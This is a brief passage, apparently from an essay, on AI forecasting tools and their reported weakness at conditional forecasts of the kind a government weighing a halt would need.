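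AI forecasters may soon predict dates more accurately than any of these people did. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts, about what would happen if something else happened first, among the things AI forecasters have yet to master. A government considering a halt needs that kind of forecast, and it will see only the outcome of the option it chooses.
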